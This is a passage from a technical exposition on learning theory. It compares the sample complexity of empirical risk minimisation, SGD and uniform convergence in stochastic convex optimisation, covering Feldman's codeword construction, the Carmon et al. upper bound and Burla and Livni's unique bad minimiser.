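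A guarantee that covers every approximate solver requires this much accuracy, because a solver could return a bad near-minimiser such as t·e_j in the unseen-coordinate problem, though a particular solver may avoid such points. An accuracy of order ε² was enough for a fixed λ, but here λ has to shrink with ε.

SGD may not even approximately minimise the empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested in 2010 that these gradient methods rely on the same regularisation and stability, because they can be seen as approximately solving a reformulation of the regularised problem. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found convex problems where this explanation fails. On these problems, SGD with η of order 1/√n has excess population risk of order 1/√n, as the theorem guarantees, but its empirical risk exceeds the minimum by a constant,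 however large n is.

The construction again uses random switches, but each switch is now rarely on. The main part of the loss is ‖α ∗ w‖, so the population risk is close to 0 everywhere in the ball. The number of coordinates is more than exponential in n, so at every step t some coordinates have a switch that was on in all the earlier examples. Because switches are rarely on, each of these is very likely to be off in all the later examples.

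A second part of the loss records these coordinates in extra dimensions of w and supplies a subgradient along one of them. SGD then takes a step of length η along that coordinate, and no later example corrects it. After n steps, w has moved along about n different coordinates. Example k has its switches on at the roughly n − k coordinates chosen after it, so its loss at the final point is about η√(n − k). When η = 1/√n, this is a constant for most examples. The same holds for the average w̄. A fresh example has almost all of these switches off, so its loss is close to 0.

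Koren and colleagues call this benign underfitting, because the output does badly on the sample and well on new data. On convex losses, SGD with this step size cannot do the opposite, which would be to do well on the sample and badly on new data. Koren and colleagues use the stability of regularised ERM to show that the expected empirical minimum is at most order 1/√n below the lowest population risk. The population risk of SGD's output is also close to the lowest, so on average the output's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most order 1/√n.

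In a class of finite VC dimension, uniform convergence rules out benign underfitting for proper learners, because on a large sample any classifier with low population risk also has low empirical risk. In the convex problem, the constant gap between the two risks also means that SGD is not stable, even on average over samples and replacements, because this average stability equals the expected gap. The only known proof that SGD learns these problems therefore relies on each example being new when SGD uses it. If we add a λ-strongly convex penalty before running SGD, the gap can still be of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing it to order 1/√n would require a constant λ, and a penalty that large could change the solution considerably.

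The effect depends on the order in which SGD sees the examples. Koren and colleagues also studied a version that draws n examples at random from the sample, with replacement. When its output is an average that gives later points less weight, this version has excess population risk of order 1/√n and also fits the sample well.

The 2022 construction needed an enormous dimension, as did the first examples of ERM's failure. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) reduced it to order n log n, which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum because benign underfitting requires uniform convergence to fail. In their construction, SGD stays at the origin for the first sixteenth of the sample, then moves towards a vector that has high loss on those early examples and low loss on the later ones. They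 also show that a second pass over the data with the same step size can raise the excess population risk from order 1/√n to a constant, so the guarantee depends heavily on fresh examples.

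## Convex losses built from codewords

In the unseen-coordinate problem, each bad minimiser lies along its own axis. R^d has only d axes, so the dimension had to be exponential in the sample size. Feldman's construction replaces the axes, which are 90 degrees apart, with directions that are at least 60 degrees apart. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d, so some empirical minimisers fail when the dimension is only six times the sample size.

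### The construction

The directions come from sign vectors, which are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1. Two sign vectors that differ in k places have inner product d − 2k. We want a large set in which any two vectors differ in at least a quarter of their places, so that their inner product is at most d/2.

To build one, we choose sign vectors one at a time, and after each choice we discard those too close to it. By Hoeffding's inequality, each choice rules out at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the 2^d sign vectors, so we can choose at least e^(d/8) > 2^(d/6) of them. Error-correcting codes need the same kind of separation, so we call the chosen vectors codewords. Dividing each by √d gives a set U of unit vectors, any two of which have inner product at most 1/2.

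An example is a subset V of U, and the loss of a candidate w is

f(w, V) = max{1/2, max_{u∈V} ⟨u, w⟩}.

The distribution D flips a fair coin for each codeword to decide whether V includes it.

The loss is convex because it is the maximum of several functions that are each constant or linear. It is also 1-Lipschitz, because each u has length 1, so moving w by a distance r changes each inner product ⟨u, w⟩, and therefore the maximum, by at most r.

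At a codeword u, the loss is 1 if V includes u. Otherwise it is 1/2, because u has inner product at most 1/2 with every other codeword. Each codeword is in V half the time, so its population risk is 3/4. The origin always has loss 1/2, the lowest possible value, so every codeword has excess risk 1/4.

### 600 parameters and 100 examples

We call a codeword missing if none of the n sampled sets includes it. A missing codeword has loss 1/2 on every example in the sample, so it minimises the empirical risk. One codeword is missing with probability 2^(−n), independently of the others, so the probability that none is missing is

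(1 − 2^(−n))^|U| ≤ exp(−2^(−n) · 2^(d/6)) ≤ 1/e whenever n ≤ d/6.

With probability at least 0.63, then, some codeword is missing, and an ERM rule that outputs it has excess risk 1/4.

With d = 600 there are at least 2^100 codewords, and a sample of 100 examples misses any given one with probability 2^(−100), so it is likely to miss at least one. One-pass SGD has expected excess risk of at most 0.1 with the same 100 examples. With d = 1,000,000, a sample of up to 166,666 examples is still likely to miss a codeword, whereas in the unseen-coordinate problem a missed coordinate is likely only up to about 20 examples.

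The failure also ends abruptly as the sample grows. If the sampled sets together include every codeword, any empirical minimiser has inner product at most 1/2 with all of them, so it also minimises the population risk. With exactly 2^100 codewords and 120 examples, the probability that at least one codeword is missing is below one in a million, so every ERM rule almost certainly succeeds on this distribution.

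### How the sample size depends on ε

A small change to the distribution gives a lower bound for smaller ε. Let D include each codeword with probability 2ε instead of 1/2, for some ε below 1/4. The population risk of a codeword is now 1/2 + ε, so its excess risk is ε. A codeword is missing from all n sets with probability (1 − 2ε)^n, which is at least e^(−4εn). Since there are at least e^(d/8) codewords, one is missing with probability at least 0.63 as long as

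n ≤ d/(32ε).

The worst-case ERM therefore needs at least order d/ε examples. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, it can fail with 312,500 examples. The bound adds little when d is smaller than about 1/ε, because every learner needs order 1/ε² examples anyway.

For uniform convergence, we use fair coins again. If k of the n sampled sets include a codeword, its empirical risk is 1/2 + k/(2n), while its population risk is 3/4. The empirical risk is therefore too low by at least ε when k/n is at most 1/2 − 2ε. For small ε, this has probability e^(−8nε²), up to a factor that matters little here. Among e^(d/8) independent codewords, we expect at least one such deviation as long as 8nε² is below about d/8, so uniform convergence needs on the order of d/ε² examples. Cheng and colleagues give an upper bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², so this lower bound is tight up to constants.

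The two requirements can differ greatly. For d = 600 and ε = 0.01, with e^75 codewords, uniform convergence is likely to fail up to about 90,000 examples, but a codeword with excess risk 0.01 is likely to be missing only up to about 3,700 examples.

A codeword can tie with the origin only if it is missing from the whole sample, so a small underestimate is not enough to make ERM fail, just as in error-free classification. Feldman could not determine whether harder convex problems would raise the number of samples ERM needs to d/ε², but Carmon and colleagues later proved that they do not.

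### Peaks and dips

In classification, a large shattered set makes learning hard for every method. There are exponentially many codewords here, but a learner can avoid them all by staying near the origin. Convexity makes this possible, because a convex loss that is lower at some codeword than at the origin must also be lower halfway between them, by at least half as much. The loss can therefore have a peak at a single codeword but not an isolated dip, so the best candidate can't be hidden at one codeword.

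Without convexity, the best proper learner, the worst-case ERM and uniform convergence all need samples of the same order. Cheng and colleagues study losses on the same ball that are 1-Lipschitz but need not be convex. They choose exponentially many well-separated points and give the loss a small tent-shaped feature around each. A slight bias in how often one of these tents appears makes its centre the best candidate, and a proper learner has to find that centre among all the others. This takes order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is also enough for uniform convergence.

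Feldman concluded that convexity does not reduce the sample complexity of ERM or uniform convergence in the worst case. This is correct up to constants for uniform convergence, but for ERM it is correct only at a fixed accuracy, because ERM needs on the order of d/ε² samples without convexity and about d/ε + 1/ε² with it.

### Losses that are quick to compute

Describing one of these losses takes one bit per codeword, which is at least 2^100 bits when d = 600. Feldman therefore gave a second version with simple losses, to show that ERM's failure does not depend on this complexity.

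The construction uses an error-correcting code that turns each message of d/2 signs into a codeword of d signs. Any two codewords differ in more than 2ρd places, where ρ is a positive constant, so we can recover the message even if up to ρd signs of the codeword are wrong. Each position j in the message has its own loss, which has the same form as before, except that V now contains the codewords whose message has +1 in position j, and 1 − ρ/2 replaces the constant 1/2. An example is now a position drawn uniformly at random. With d = 600, there are 300 positions, so nine bits can specify one.

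To find a bad minimiser after n ≤ d/4 examples, we write −1 in every sampled position of the message and +1 in the others. None of the sampled sets includes the resulting codeword, so it minimises the empirical risk. At least half of the positions are not in the sample, and on each of these the codeword has loss 1 instead of 1 − ρ/2, so its excess risk is at least ρ/4. Such a minimiser exists for every sample, whereas in the first version there was some chance that the sampled sets together included every codeword.

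To compute the loss at w, we decode the signs of w and check whether the decoded message has +1 in position j. If it does, and the inner product of w with the message's codeword is above 1 − ρ/2, the loss is that inner product. Otherwise the loss is 1 − ρ/2. Decoding finds any codeword whose inner product with w is above 1 − ρ/2, because the signs of w then differ from those of the codeword in at most ρd places. Known codes can be encoded and decoded in time proportional to d, so the loss can be computed in linear time. Finding the bad minimiser takes little more computation than one encoding.

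Another objection, from a reviewer of Feldman's paper, was that no single training example with a standard loss function appeared to produce losses like these. The reviewer wrote that, if so, the theorems would be irrelevant to machine learning, but raised the paper's score for potential impact after Feldman replied. The linear-time version does not remove this concern, because a loss can be easy to compute and still look nothing like those used in practice. The construction shows that convexity and a Lipschitz bound are not enough for the dimension-free guarantee that ERM has in linear prediction. Feldman asks whether some broader class of losses could cover most practical problems and still have uniform convergence at a dimension-independent rate.

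### Smooth losses

The first construction has kinks wherever the maximum switches from one function to another. Many results in optimisation assume instead that the loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Feldman shows that smoothness does not save ERM by using the loss

h(w, V) = Σ_{u∈V} max{0, ⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8}².

At most one term of this sum is non-zero. If ⟨u, w⟩ is above 7/8, then w is within distance 1/2 of u, and the codewords are at least distance 1 apart. The gradient therefore has length at most 1/4 and changes at most twice as fast as w. (Feldman gives the second constant as 1, which would require halving the loss.)

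A codeword has loss 1/64 if V includes it and 0 otherwise, so its population risk is 1/128, while the origin's is 0. The probability that some codeword is missing has not changed, so when n ≤ d/6, an empirical minimiser with excess risk 1/128 exists with probability at least 0.63.

Smoothness alone can't reduce the sample size needed by the best learner to order 1/ε, although Feldman also remarks that it does. The losses in the one-dimensional coin problem are linear between −1 and 1, and so perfectly smooth, yet every learner needs order 1/ε² examples. A faster rate needs a further condition. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) gives bounds for ERM in prediction problems with a smooth loss. The bounds contain a term of order √(L*/n), where L* is the lowest achievable risk, so they fall as fast as 1/n only when L* is close to zero.

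### An ℓ₁ penalty

Adding a multiple of ‖w‖² to the empirical risk makes ERM succeed on all these problems. Another common choice, the ℓ₁ penalty λ‖w‖₁, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. It has no curvature except at its kinks, and Feldman shows that it does not have the same effect.

Feldman moves the smooth construction to a region where the penalty is linear, then cancels the penalty. The candidates form a ball of radius 2, and adding the unit vector (1, …, 1)/√d to every codeword makes each of its coordinates either 0 or 2/√d. Where no coordinate is negative, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coordinates. Feldman subtracts λ times this sum from every loss, which keeps the losses convex. Adding the penalty cancels the subtracted term, so a missing codeword minimises the penalised empirical risk. Its excess risk is still at least 1/128. This works for any λ up to 1/√d,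 beyond which the penalty is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

The same trick doesn't work against the squared penalty. Unlike subtracting a linear function, subtracting a positive multiple of ‖w‖² from a convex loss that is flat somewhere makes it non-convex.

### Other norms

So far we have used Euclidean length to measure both the size of w and the Lipschitz constant. The ℓ_p norm generalises this length to (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where p = 2 gives Euclidean length and p = ∞ means the largest absolute coordinate. The choice of norm can greatly change how many examples the best learner needs.

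The lower bound for ERM extends to ℓ_p norms by rescaling. For a sign vector s, the candidate s/d^(1/p) has ℓ_p norm 1. If we divide inner products with s by d^(1−1/p), its value is 1 against its own codeword and at most 1/2 against the others. The losses are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ_p norm, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So for every p from 1 to ∞, some ERM has excess risk 1/4 with probability at least 0.63 when n ≤ d/6.

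For p = 1, other learners need only on the order of log(d)/ε² examples, so ERM is still far from optimal in high dimensions. For p = ∞, every learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, so ERM is no longer at a disadvantage.

### Steep losses in the plane

Efficient learners still exist if we drop the Lipschitz condition and require only that losses lie between 0 and 1. On a Euclidean ball they need about 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, in any dimension. But Feldman proves that the worst-case ERM can need infinitely many examples even in dimension 2.

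The codewords are now m evenly spaced points on the unit circle. Each codeword u in V contributes a term that is 0 while ⟨u, w⟩ is at most 1 − 2/m² and then rises linearly to 1 as w reaches u. The sum of these terms is convex, and it stays between 0 and 1 because no two terms overlap. If a fair coin decides whether each codeword is in V, every codeword has population risk 1/2, while the origin has risk 0.

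If m is at least 2^n, some point is missing from the sample with probability at least 0.63, and an ERM that outputs it has excess risk 1/2. We can choose m as large as we like, so no sample size works for every distribution. For ten examples we can take m = 1,024. Each term then rises from 0 to 1 as ⟨u, w⟩ increases by about two millionths, a slope of about 524,000. A Lipschitz bound limits this slope, so m can no longer be arbitrarily large.

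### The minimisers that succeed

These lower bounds apply to the worst-case ERM. In the first construction, the origin is also an empirical minimiser, and it has zero excess risk. One-pass SGD starts at the origin and never moves, because every loss is flat there. Regularised ERM also returns the origin, because the origin minimises both the empirical risk and the penalty.

Bad minimisers occupy very little of the unit ball. The points whose inner product with a given codeword exceeds 1/2 all fit inside a ball of radius √(3/4). For d = 600, this smaller ball has (3/4)^300, or about 3·10^(−38), of the unit ball's volume. Even with 2^100 codewords, these regions together make up less than one part in 20 million of the unit ball. Every point outside them minimises both the empirical and the population risk, so an ERM rule that chose uniformly at random among the minimisers would almost always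 succeed.

Feldman points out this limitation and asks whether a bad minimiser can be unique when the dimension is only linear in n. In the unseen-coordinate problem, a small extra term pulled every coordinate towards 1, which favoured all the unseen axes at once. Feldman found a similar change much harder to analyse here. This may be partly because the codewords point in so many directions. A random sign vector in 600 dimensions, scaled to length 1, typically has an inner product of only about 0.04 with any fixed unit vector, so a fixed pull would hardly favour most codewords.

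A second question was whether the bad minimiser's empirical risk could also be lower than every good candidate's by a margin that shrinks only polynomially with d. If so, gradient descent could find it in a polynomial number of steps. Burla and Livni later answered both questions by building on the error-correcting-code construction.

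## The upper bound that holds for every empirical minimiser

Feldman's codewords show that the worst-case ERM needs at least order d/ε examples, but in 2016 the best upper bound, from uniform convergence, was of order d/ε². Carmon and colleagues closed this gap in 2023 by proving that order d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM, up to a logarithmic factor.

Their theorem assumes that every loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and between −1 and 1 on the unit ball of R^d. Let w⋆ be the best candidate. If

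n ≥ 3d·ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε²,

then with probability at least 3/4, every w in the ball with F_S(w) ≤ F_S(w⋆) + ε has excess risk at most 40ε.

Every exact minimiser meets this condition, and so does every ε-ERM, because the minimum of F_S is at most F_S(w⋆). In the problem with unseen coordinates, some near-minimisers had an excess risk about a hundred times their extra empirical risk. Once n reaches the bound in the theorem, however, an ε-ERM has excess risk at most 40ε. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) uses this version for ε-ERMs and notes that the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

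To guarantee an excess risk of 0.1, we set ε = 0.0025. The theorem then requires about 11,600 examples per parameter plus another 6.4 million. The older argument, with the constants that Avetisyan and colleagues give, requires about 65,000 examples per parameter. For 1,000 parameters, the theorem requires 18 million examples and the older argument requires 65 million. Below about 120 parameters, the older bound is smaller because of the theorem's fixed 6.4 million.

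### Splitting each loss at the optimum

The proof splits each loss into a straight part and a curved part. Imagine the graph of one loss as a bowl, with a straight line touching it at w⋆ (in higher dimensions, a flat sheet). Since the loss is convex, the bowl never dips below the line. The Bregman divergence at w is the vertical distance from the line up to the bowl:

B_z(w) = f(w, z) − f(w⋆, z) − ⟨g_z, w − w⋆⟩,

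where g_z is the gradient of the loss at w⋆. The divergence is zero at w⋆ and never negative. It is also at most 4, because both the change in the loss and the change along the line are at most 2 on the unit ball.

Write B(w) and G for the averages of B_z(w) and g_z over the distribution D, and B_S(w) and G_S for their averages over the sample. Then

F(w) − F(w⋆) = ⟨G, w − w⋆⟩ + B(w),

F_S(w) − F_S(w⋆) = ⟨G_S, w − w⋆⟩ + B_S(w).

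Suppose first that the losses are smooth and w⋆ lies strictly inside the ball. Then the population risk has zero gradient at w⋆, so G = 0 and the excess risk of w is exactly B(w). The empirical gradient G_S at w⋆ is an average of n random vectors, so it is usually close to zero but not exactly zero. If its length is at most ε, it changes F_S(w) − F_S(w⋆) by at most 2ε, because no two points of the ball are more than 2 apart. An exact minimiser ŵ has F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w⋆), and therefore B_S(ŵ) ≤ 2ε. So ERM can output a candidate with excess risk above 4ε only if the candidate's average divergence on the sample is less than half its true value.

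### A coin that rarely lands heads

This kind of underestimate is unlikely even with few examples. Carmon and colleagues explain why by comparing biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 − ε from one with probability 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, but telling probability ε from 2ε takes only on the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01 and 1,000 flips, the nearly fair coins average 490 and 510 heads, with a standard deviation of about 16, so we often confuse them. The other two coins average 10 and 20 heads, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4, so we can usually tell them apart.

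The divergence behaves like a rare-heads coin. It lies between 0 and 4, so if its mean B(w) is small, its variance is at most 4B(w), which is also small. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then gives

P(B_S(w) ≤ B(w)/2) ≤ exp(−B(w)·n/40).

On the order of 1/ε examples are enough to rule out a single bad candidate. This resembles classification with error-free labels, because w⋆ has zero divergence on every example and a bad candidate soon accumulates some.

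There are infinitely many candidates, so the proof uses a net, a finite set of points such that every point of the ball is within ε/3 of one of them. Moving to the nearest net point changes both risks by at most ε/3. A net of (12/ε)^d points is enough. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is about 10³⁰⁸ points, but the required sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is 709. For a net point with divergence above 16ε, the probability of underestimating the divergence by half is at most e^(−εn/3). The sum of these probabilities over the net is negligible once n is somewhat above 3d·ln(12/ε)/ε, which accounts for the d/ε in the theorem.

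We can bound the tilt without a net, because a bound on the single vector G_S − G controls the linear part for every candidate at once. Since g_z and G have length at most 1, the expected squared length of G_S − G is at most 4/n in any dimension. By Markov's inequality, this length exceeds ε with probability at most 4/(ε²n), which is 0.1 when n = 40/ε².

As in error-free classification, ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence because it only requires the divergence of bad candidates to be accurate to within a factor of two.

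### When the optimum lies on the boundary

If w⋆ is on the boundary of the ball, the population risk may slope downwards at w⋆ in a direction that leaves the ball. Then G is not zero, and a bad candidate may have little or no divergence. This happens in the one-dimensional coin problem from the lower bound for all learners, where the loss is |w − z| and z is 1 slightly more often than −1. The best candidate is w⋆ = 1. Every loss is a straight line between −1 and 1, so the divergence is zero everywhere and all the excess risk is in the linear part.

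The proof still works because w⋆ is the best point of the ball, so ⟨G, w − w⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every w in it. Suppose again that G_S is within ε of G, and let w be a candidate with F_S(w) ≤ F_S(w⋆) + ε. Then

⟨G, w − w⋆⟩ + B_S(w) ≤ F_S(w) − F_S(w⋆) + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

Both terms on the left are nonnegative, so each is at most 3ε. The linear part therefore contributes at most 3ε to the excess risk of w. If the excess risk is much larger than 3ε, the divergence B(w) must be large while B_S(w) is small, which we have already seen is unlikely. Carmon and colleagues allow more error at each step, partly to account for the move to the net, and so arrive at 40ε. If the losses have kinks, they replace the gradients with subgradients, chosen so that their average G satisfies the same inequality.

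The two lower bounds for ERM correspond to the two parts of the split. In the coin problem, the excess risk is entirely linear, and telling the directions apart takes 1/ε² examples. In Feldman's construction, the best candidate is the origin, where every loss is flat, so the linear part is zero. A codeword's divergence is 1/2 on examples that include it and 0 on all others, and ruling out all the bad codewords takes d/ε examples. Carmon and colleagues describe ERM on convex problems as a combination of low-dimensional agnostic learning and high-dimensional realisable learning.

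They also write, too strongly, that in PAC learning "all optimization algorithms share the same statistical rate", and extend this to all learning algorithms. Every ERM matches the best learner up to logarithmic factors, but a learner that ignores its data never succeeds, and with error-free labels a majority vote can need fewer examples than the worst-case ERM by a factor of log(1/ε). Feldman writes more carefully that the three sample sizes "nearly coincide" in binary classification, which is accurate for noisy labels.

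### The three sample sizes in numbers

For convex losses on the Euclidean ball, with ε = 0.01 and without constants and logarithms, the three sample sizes are:

| | Order | d = 100 | d = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best learner | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst-case ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 20,000 | 100 million |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 1 million | 10 billion |

With 100 parameters, ERM needs at most twice as many examples as the best learner, although a uniform convergence analysis would suggest 100 times as many. With a million parameters, the worst-case ERM needs 10,000 times as many examples as the best learner.

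### Where the gap closes

When d is at most about 1/ε, the 1/ε² term dominates, and every ERM is optimal up to logarithms. The excess risk of the worst-case ERM with n examples is of order d/n + 1/√n, so ERM is near-optimal as long as d is at most about √n. With a million examples, that allows about 1,000 parameters. For any fixed d, ERM therefore becomes near-optimal as the sample grows. When d is larger than n, the bound gives no guarantee.

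The gap also closes in linear prediction, where the loss depends on w only through ⟨w, a⟩ for a feature vector a of length at most 1. Examples are hinge loss, logistic loss, and squared loss with bounded responses. Avetisyan and colleagues derive uniform convergence for such losses by symmetrisation, as for VC classes, followed by a step called contraction. After symmetrisation, we have to bound the expected maximum, over w, of the average loss with random signs σ₁, …, σₙ attached. If the loss is a 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction, two losses differ by no more than the predictions do. By the contraction lemma, we can therefore replace each loss by the prediction itself without lowering the expected maximum. The maximum is then the largest inner product of w with the vector (σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ)/n. Over the unit ball this equals the length of the vector, which is at most 1/√n on average.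 Symmetrisation adds a factor of 2, so every ERM has expected excess risk at most 2/√n, and 400 examples are enough for 0.1 regardless of the number of parameters.

On the cube, where every coordinate of w lies between −1 and 1, the gap closes because the other learners need more data. Here the Lipschitz condition measures distance by the largest coordinate change. Cheng and colleagues prove that the best learner, the worst-case ERM and uniform convergence all need order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. With a million parameters and ε = 0.01, all three rows of the table would be 10 billion.

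Their lower bound uses the same d coins as Levy and Duchi's problem on the Euclidean ball. The dimension cancelled there because the length limit kept each coordinate of the best candidate to 1/√d. The cube has no such limit, so the best candidate is the corner given by the coins' favoured signs. If the coins have bias ρ, each coordinate with the wrong sign adds at least ρ/d to the excess risk. When ρ is a suitable multiple of ε, the learner must get most signs right, which takes order 1/ε² flips of each of the d coins.

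A convex problem can thus be as hard as learning d unrelated labels, even with linear losses. Cheng and colleagues point out that allowing non-convex losses or requiring some coordinates to be integers makes the problem on the cube harder by at most a constant factor.

### Other norms

Carmon and colleagues extend their theorem to the unit ball of any norm. The d/ε term stays the same, because a net of about (1/ε)^d points works for every norm. The other term becomes the number of examples needed for uniform convergence when all losses are linear. That number is of order 1/ε² for the Euclidean norm, log(d)/ε² for the ℓ₁ norm and d/ε² for the ℓ∞ norm. The failure probability δ affects the bound only through an additional term of order log(1/δ)/ε².

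For ℓ_p norms with p between 2 and ∞, the linear term is of order d^(1−2/p)/ε². Avetisyan and colleagues give the same order for projected SGD. Every ERM therefore matches SGD's guarantee, up to logarithms, until the d/ε term becomes larger at about d = ε^(−p/2), which never happens on the cube (p = ∞). With ε = 0.01, the d/ε term becomes larger at about 100 parameters for p = 2 and 10,000 for p = 4.

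The general theorem also treats the range of a loss separately from its slope. If the losses stay between −c and c but are L-Lipschitz with L much larger than c, the straight line in the definition of the divergence can fall far below any value the loss takes. The divergence can then be of order L, which weakens the coin argument. The proof avoids this by stopping the line from falling by more than 2c, which keeps the divergence between 0 and 4c.

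ERM can also be optimal where uniform convergence fails completely. Cheng and colleagues study smooth, strongly convex losses where the candidates are all points with integer coordinates, and assume that differences between losses have light tails. No finite number of examples gives uniform convergence here, because the errors grow without limit far from the optimum. ERM still succeeds with a finite number, which is within a constant factor of the fewest any learner needs. Strong convexity gives distant candidates such a high risk that random errors are very unlikely to make one look best.

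### Judging ERM one problem at a time

So far we have measured ERM by its worst case over all distributions. Two papers from 2026 compare it with the best possible method on or near a particular problem. In both, ERM is called sample average approximation, its usual name in operations research.

*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) studies linear objectives. The learner sees n Gaussian observations with unknown mean μ and picks a point w in a compact convex set to maximise ⟨w, μ⟩. ERM substitutes the sample mean for μ. Its worst expected excess risk is at most 2W/√n, where W measures the width of the set relative to the noise, and no method can guarantee less than about 0.29·W/√n. ERM is therefore within a factor of seven of the best method on every compact convex set, in any dimension. This agrees with the split by Carmon and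 colleagues, because linear losses have no divergence.

ERM often does much better on a particular problem than in its worst case. Suppose the set is the unit disc, μ has length 1, and the noise has variance 1 in each direction. If the direction of the sample mean is off by a small angle θ, the excess risk is about θ²/2, so the expected excess risk is about 1/(2n). For n = 10,000 this is 0.00005, compared with a worst case of order 0.01. The best achievable rate near a given μ is 1/√n if several decisions tie for best and 1/n at an ordinary curved boundary. It can be 1/n² where the boundary bends so sharply that the best decision barely changes with μ. With Gaussian data, ERM achieves the best rate in all three cases and does not need the noise level as an input.

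With heavier tails, ERM may not achieve the best rate. Yang and Yuan let the data distribution differ from a reference distribution by an amount too small to detect reliably from n examples. If the reference has Laplace tails and the best rate is 1/n², the worst-case expected excess risk of ERM is of order 1/n. Limiting extreme observations before averaging restores the 1/n² rate. The slower rate comes from rare samples with very large errors, which affect the expectation but matter much less for a guarantee that allows a fixed failure probability δ.

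*Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (Jiang and Pananjady, 2026) gives a more extreme example of this kind, with error measured by the expected squared distance to the best candidate and no bound on the size of w. The loss in one dimension is aw²/2 + bw, where a and b are independent normal variables with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. The population risk is w²/2 − w, which is smallest at w = 1. ERM divides minus the average of b by the average of a, which is occasionally close to zero, so its expected squared error is infinite at every sample size.

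This is weak evidence against ERM in the usual sense. With 100 examples, the probability that the average of a is negative is below 10^(−22). Some of the individual losses are also non-convex, since a is negative about 16% of the time. On the unit ball, no output could be far from the best candidate.

Their evidence against averaged SGD is more practical. On a two-dimensional quadratic problem, its error resembles the theoretical limit only after about a million examples. Jiang and Pananjady propose a method called VISOR. In each round, it estimates the gradient at the current point from a fresh batch of examples and uses this estimate to correct the steps of SGD. On quadratic problems, VISOR matches their lower bound for the particular problem up to a logarithmic factor in the required sample size.

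## A convex problem in which every empirical minimiser fails

In Feldman's first construction, bad minimisers are so rare that an ERM rule choosing among the minimisers at random would almost always succeed. The construction therefore leaves open whether a typical minimiser, or at least a well-chosen one, does well on every convex problem, so that ERM fails only when an adversary breaks the ties. The infinite-dimensional problem with unseen coordinates has only one minimiser, and it is bad, but the empirical loss at the origin is so close to the minimum that a learner allowed almost any tolerance can return the origin instead.

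Burla and Livni showed in February 2026 that this hope fails even when the dimension is proportional to the sample size. For every n, they construct a problem with convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball in dimension d = 6n. With probability at least 1/2, the empirical risk has a single minimiser, whose excess risk is at least a positive constant independent of n. The same lower bound holds for every ε-ERM, for some ε of order n^(−3/2). This answers both questions Feldman asked in 2016. A bad minimiser can be unique in dimension linear in n, and the gap in empirical risk between it and every good candidate can shrink only polynomially in n. Regularised ERM and one-pass SGD still learn the problem.

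### Guess and check

The motivation comes from deep learning. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit the examples in many ways, some of them useless on new data. A common explanation for why training works anyway is that gradient descent tends to find the good fits. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this explanation in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradient descent. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly.

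The number of guesses needed grows quickly with the number of examples, so Chiang and colleagues used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. Their network had more than 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Guess and check still reached a test accuracy similar to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis" that good fits take up much more of the space of weights than bad ones.

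However, the comparison favoured guess and check. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss, and their slides acknowledge that SGD does much better without this restriction. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the starting weights had also worsened SGD's results. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images from the original starting weights and 96.3% from standard ones, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. Wider networks improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, while deeper networks made both worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check deteriorates with width until it is no better than chance, but improves with depth. Whether networks need gradient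 descent to generalise therefore seems to depend on the problem.

Suppose we draw points of the ball at random until one has empirical risk within ε of the minimum. Burla and Livni prove that, on their convex problem with ε of order n^(−3/2), this method fails for at least half of all samples, whichever point it returns.

This result implies little about neural networks, whose losses are not convex, or even about typical convex problems. In linear prediction, for example, every ERM rule succeeds. Burla and Livni acknowledge that their result concerns generic minimisers and not generic problems. They study the worst case because SGD and regularised ERM learn *every* convex problem with Lipschitz losses. Minimisers fail on some of these problems, so minimisers generally doing well can't explain why SGD and regularised ERM succeed on all of them.

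In a summary for the ICML conference, Burla and Livni conclude that it matters which algorithm chooses among the solutions that fit the data. Their example supports the stronger conclusion that a successful algorithm cannot minimise the empirical risk exactly, because the example has only one exact minimiser.

### Why random noise is not enough

The construction starts from Feldman's losses, which are based on an error-correcting code. Each example is a random position i in a message of k signs, and its loss h(v, i) is flat except near the codewords whose message has +1 in position i. For a sample S, let c_S be the codeword, scaled to length 1, whose message has −1 in the sampled positions and +1 in all the others. This codeword overfits S.

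To make every ERM fail, we need an extra term that pulls the minimiser away from the origin and towards c_S.

Adding a noise term ⟨v, δᵢ⟩, where each position i has its own vector δᵢ, would usually stop the origin from being a minimiser, because the average noise over a sample is rarely exactly zero. But the noise must also favour c_S. Burla and Livni point out that the average noise vector is within about 1/√n of its mean, so its inner products with all the codewords are simultaneously within about 1/√n of values that don't depend on the sample. The mean is a fixed vector, so it can't favour every codeword that might turn out to be c_S.

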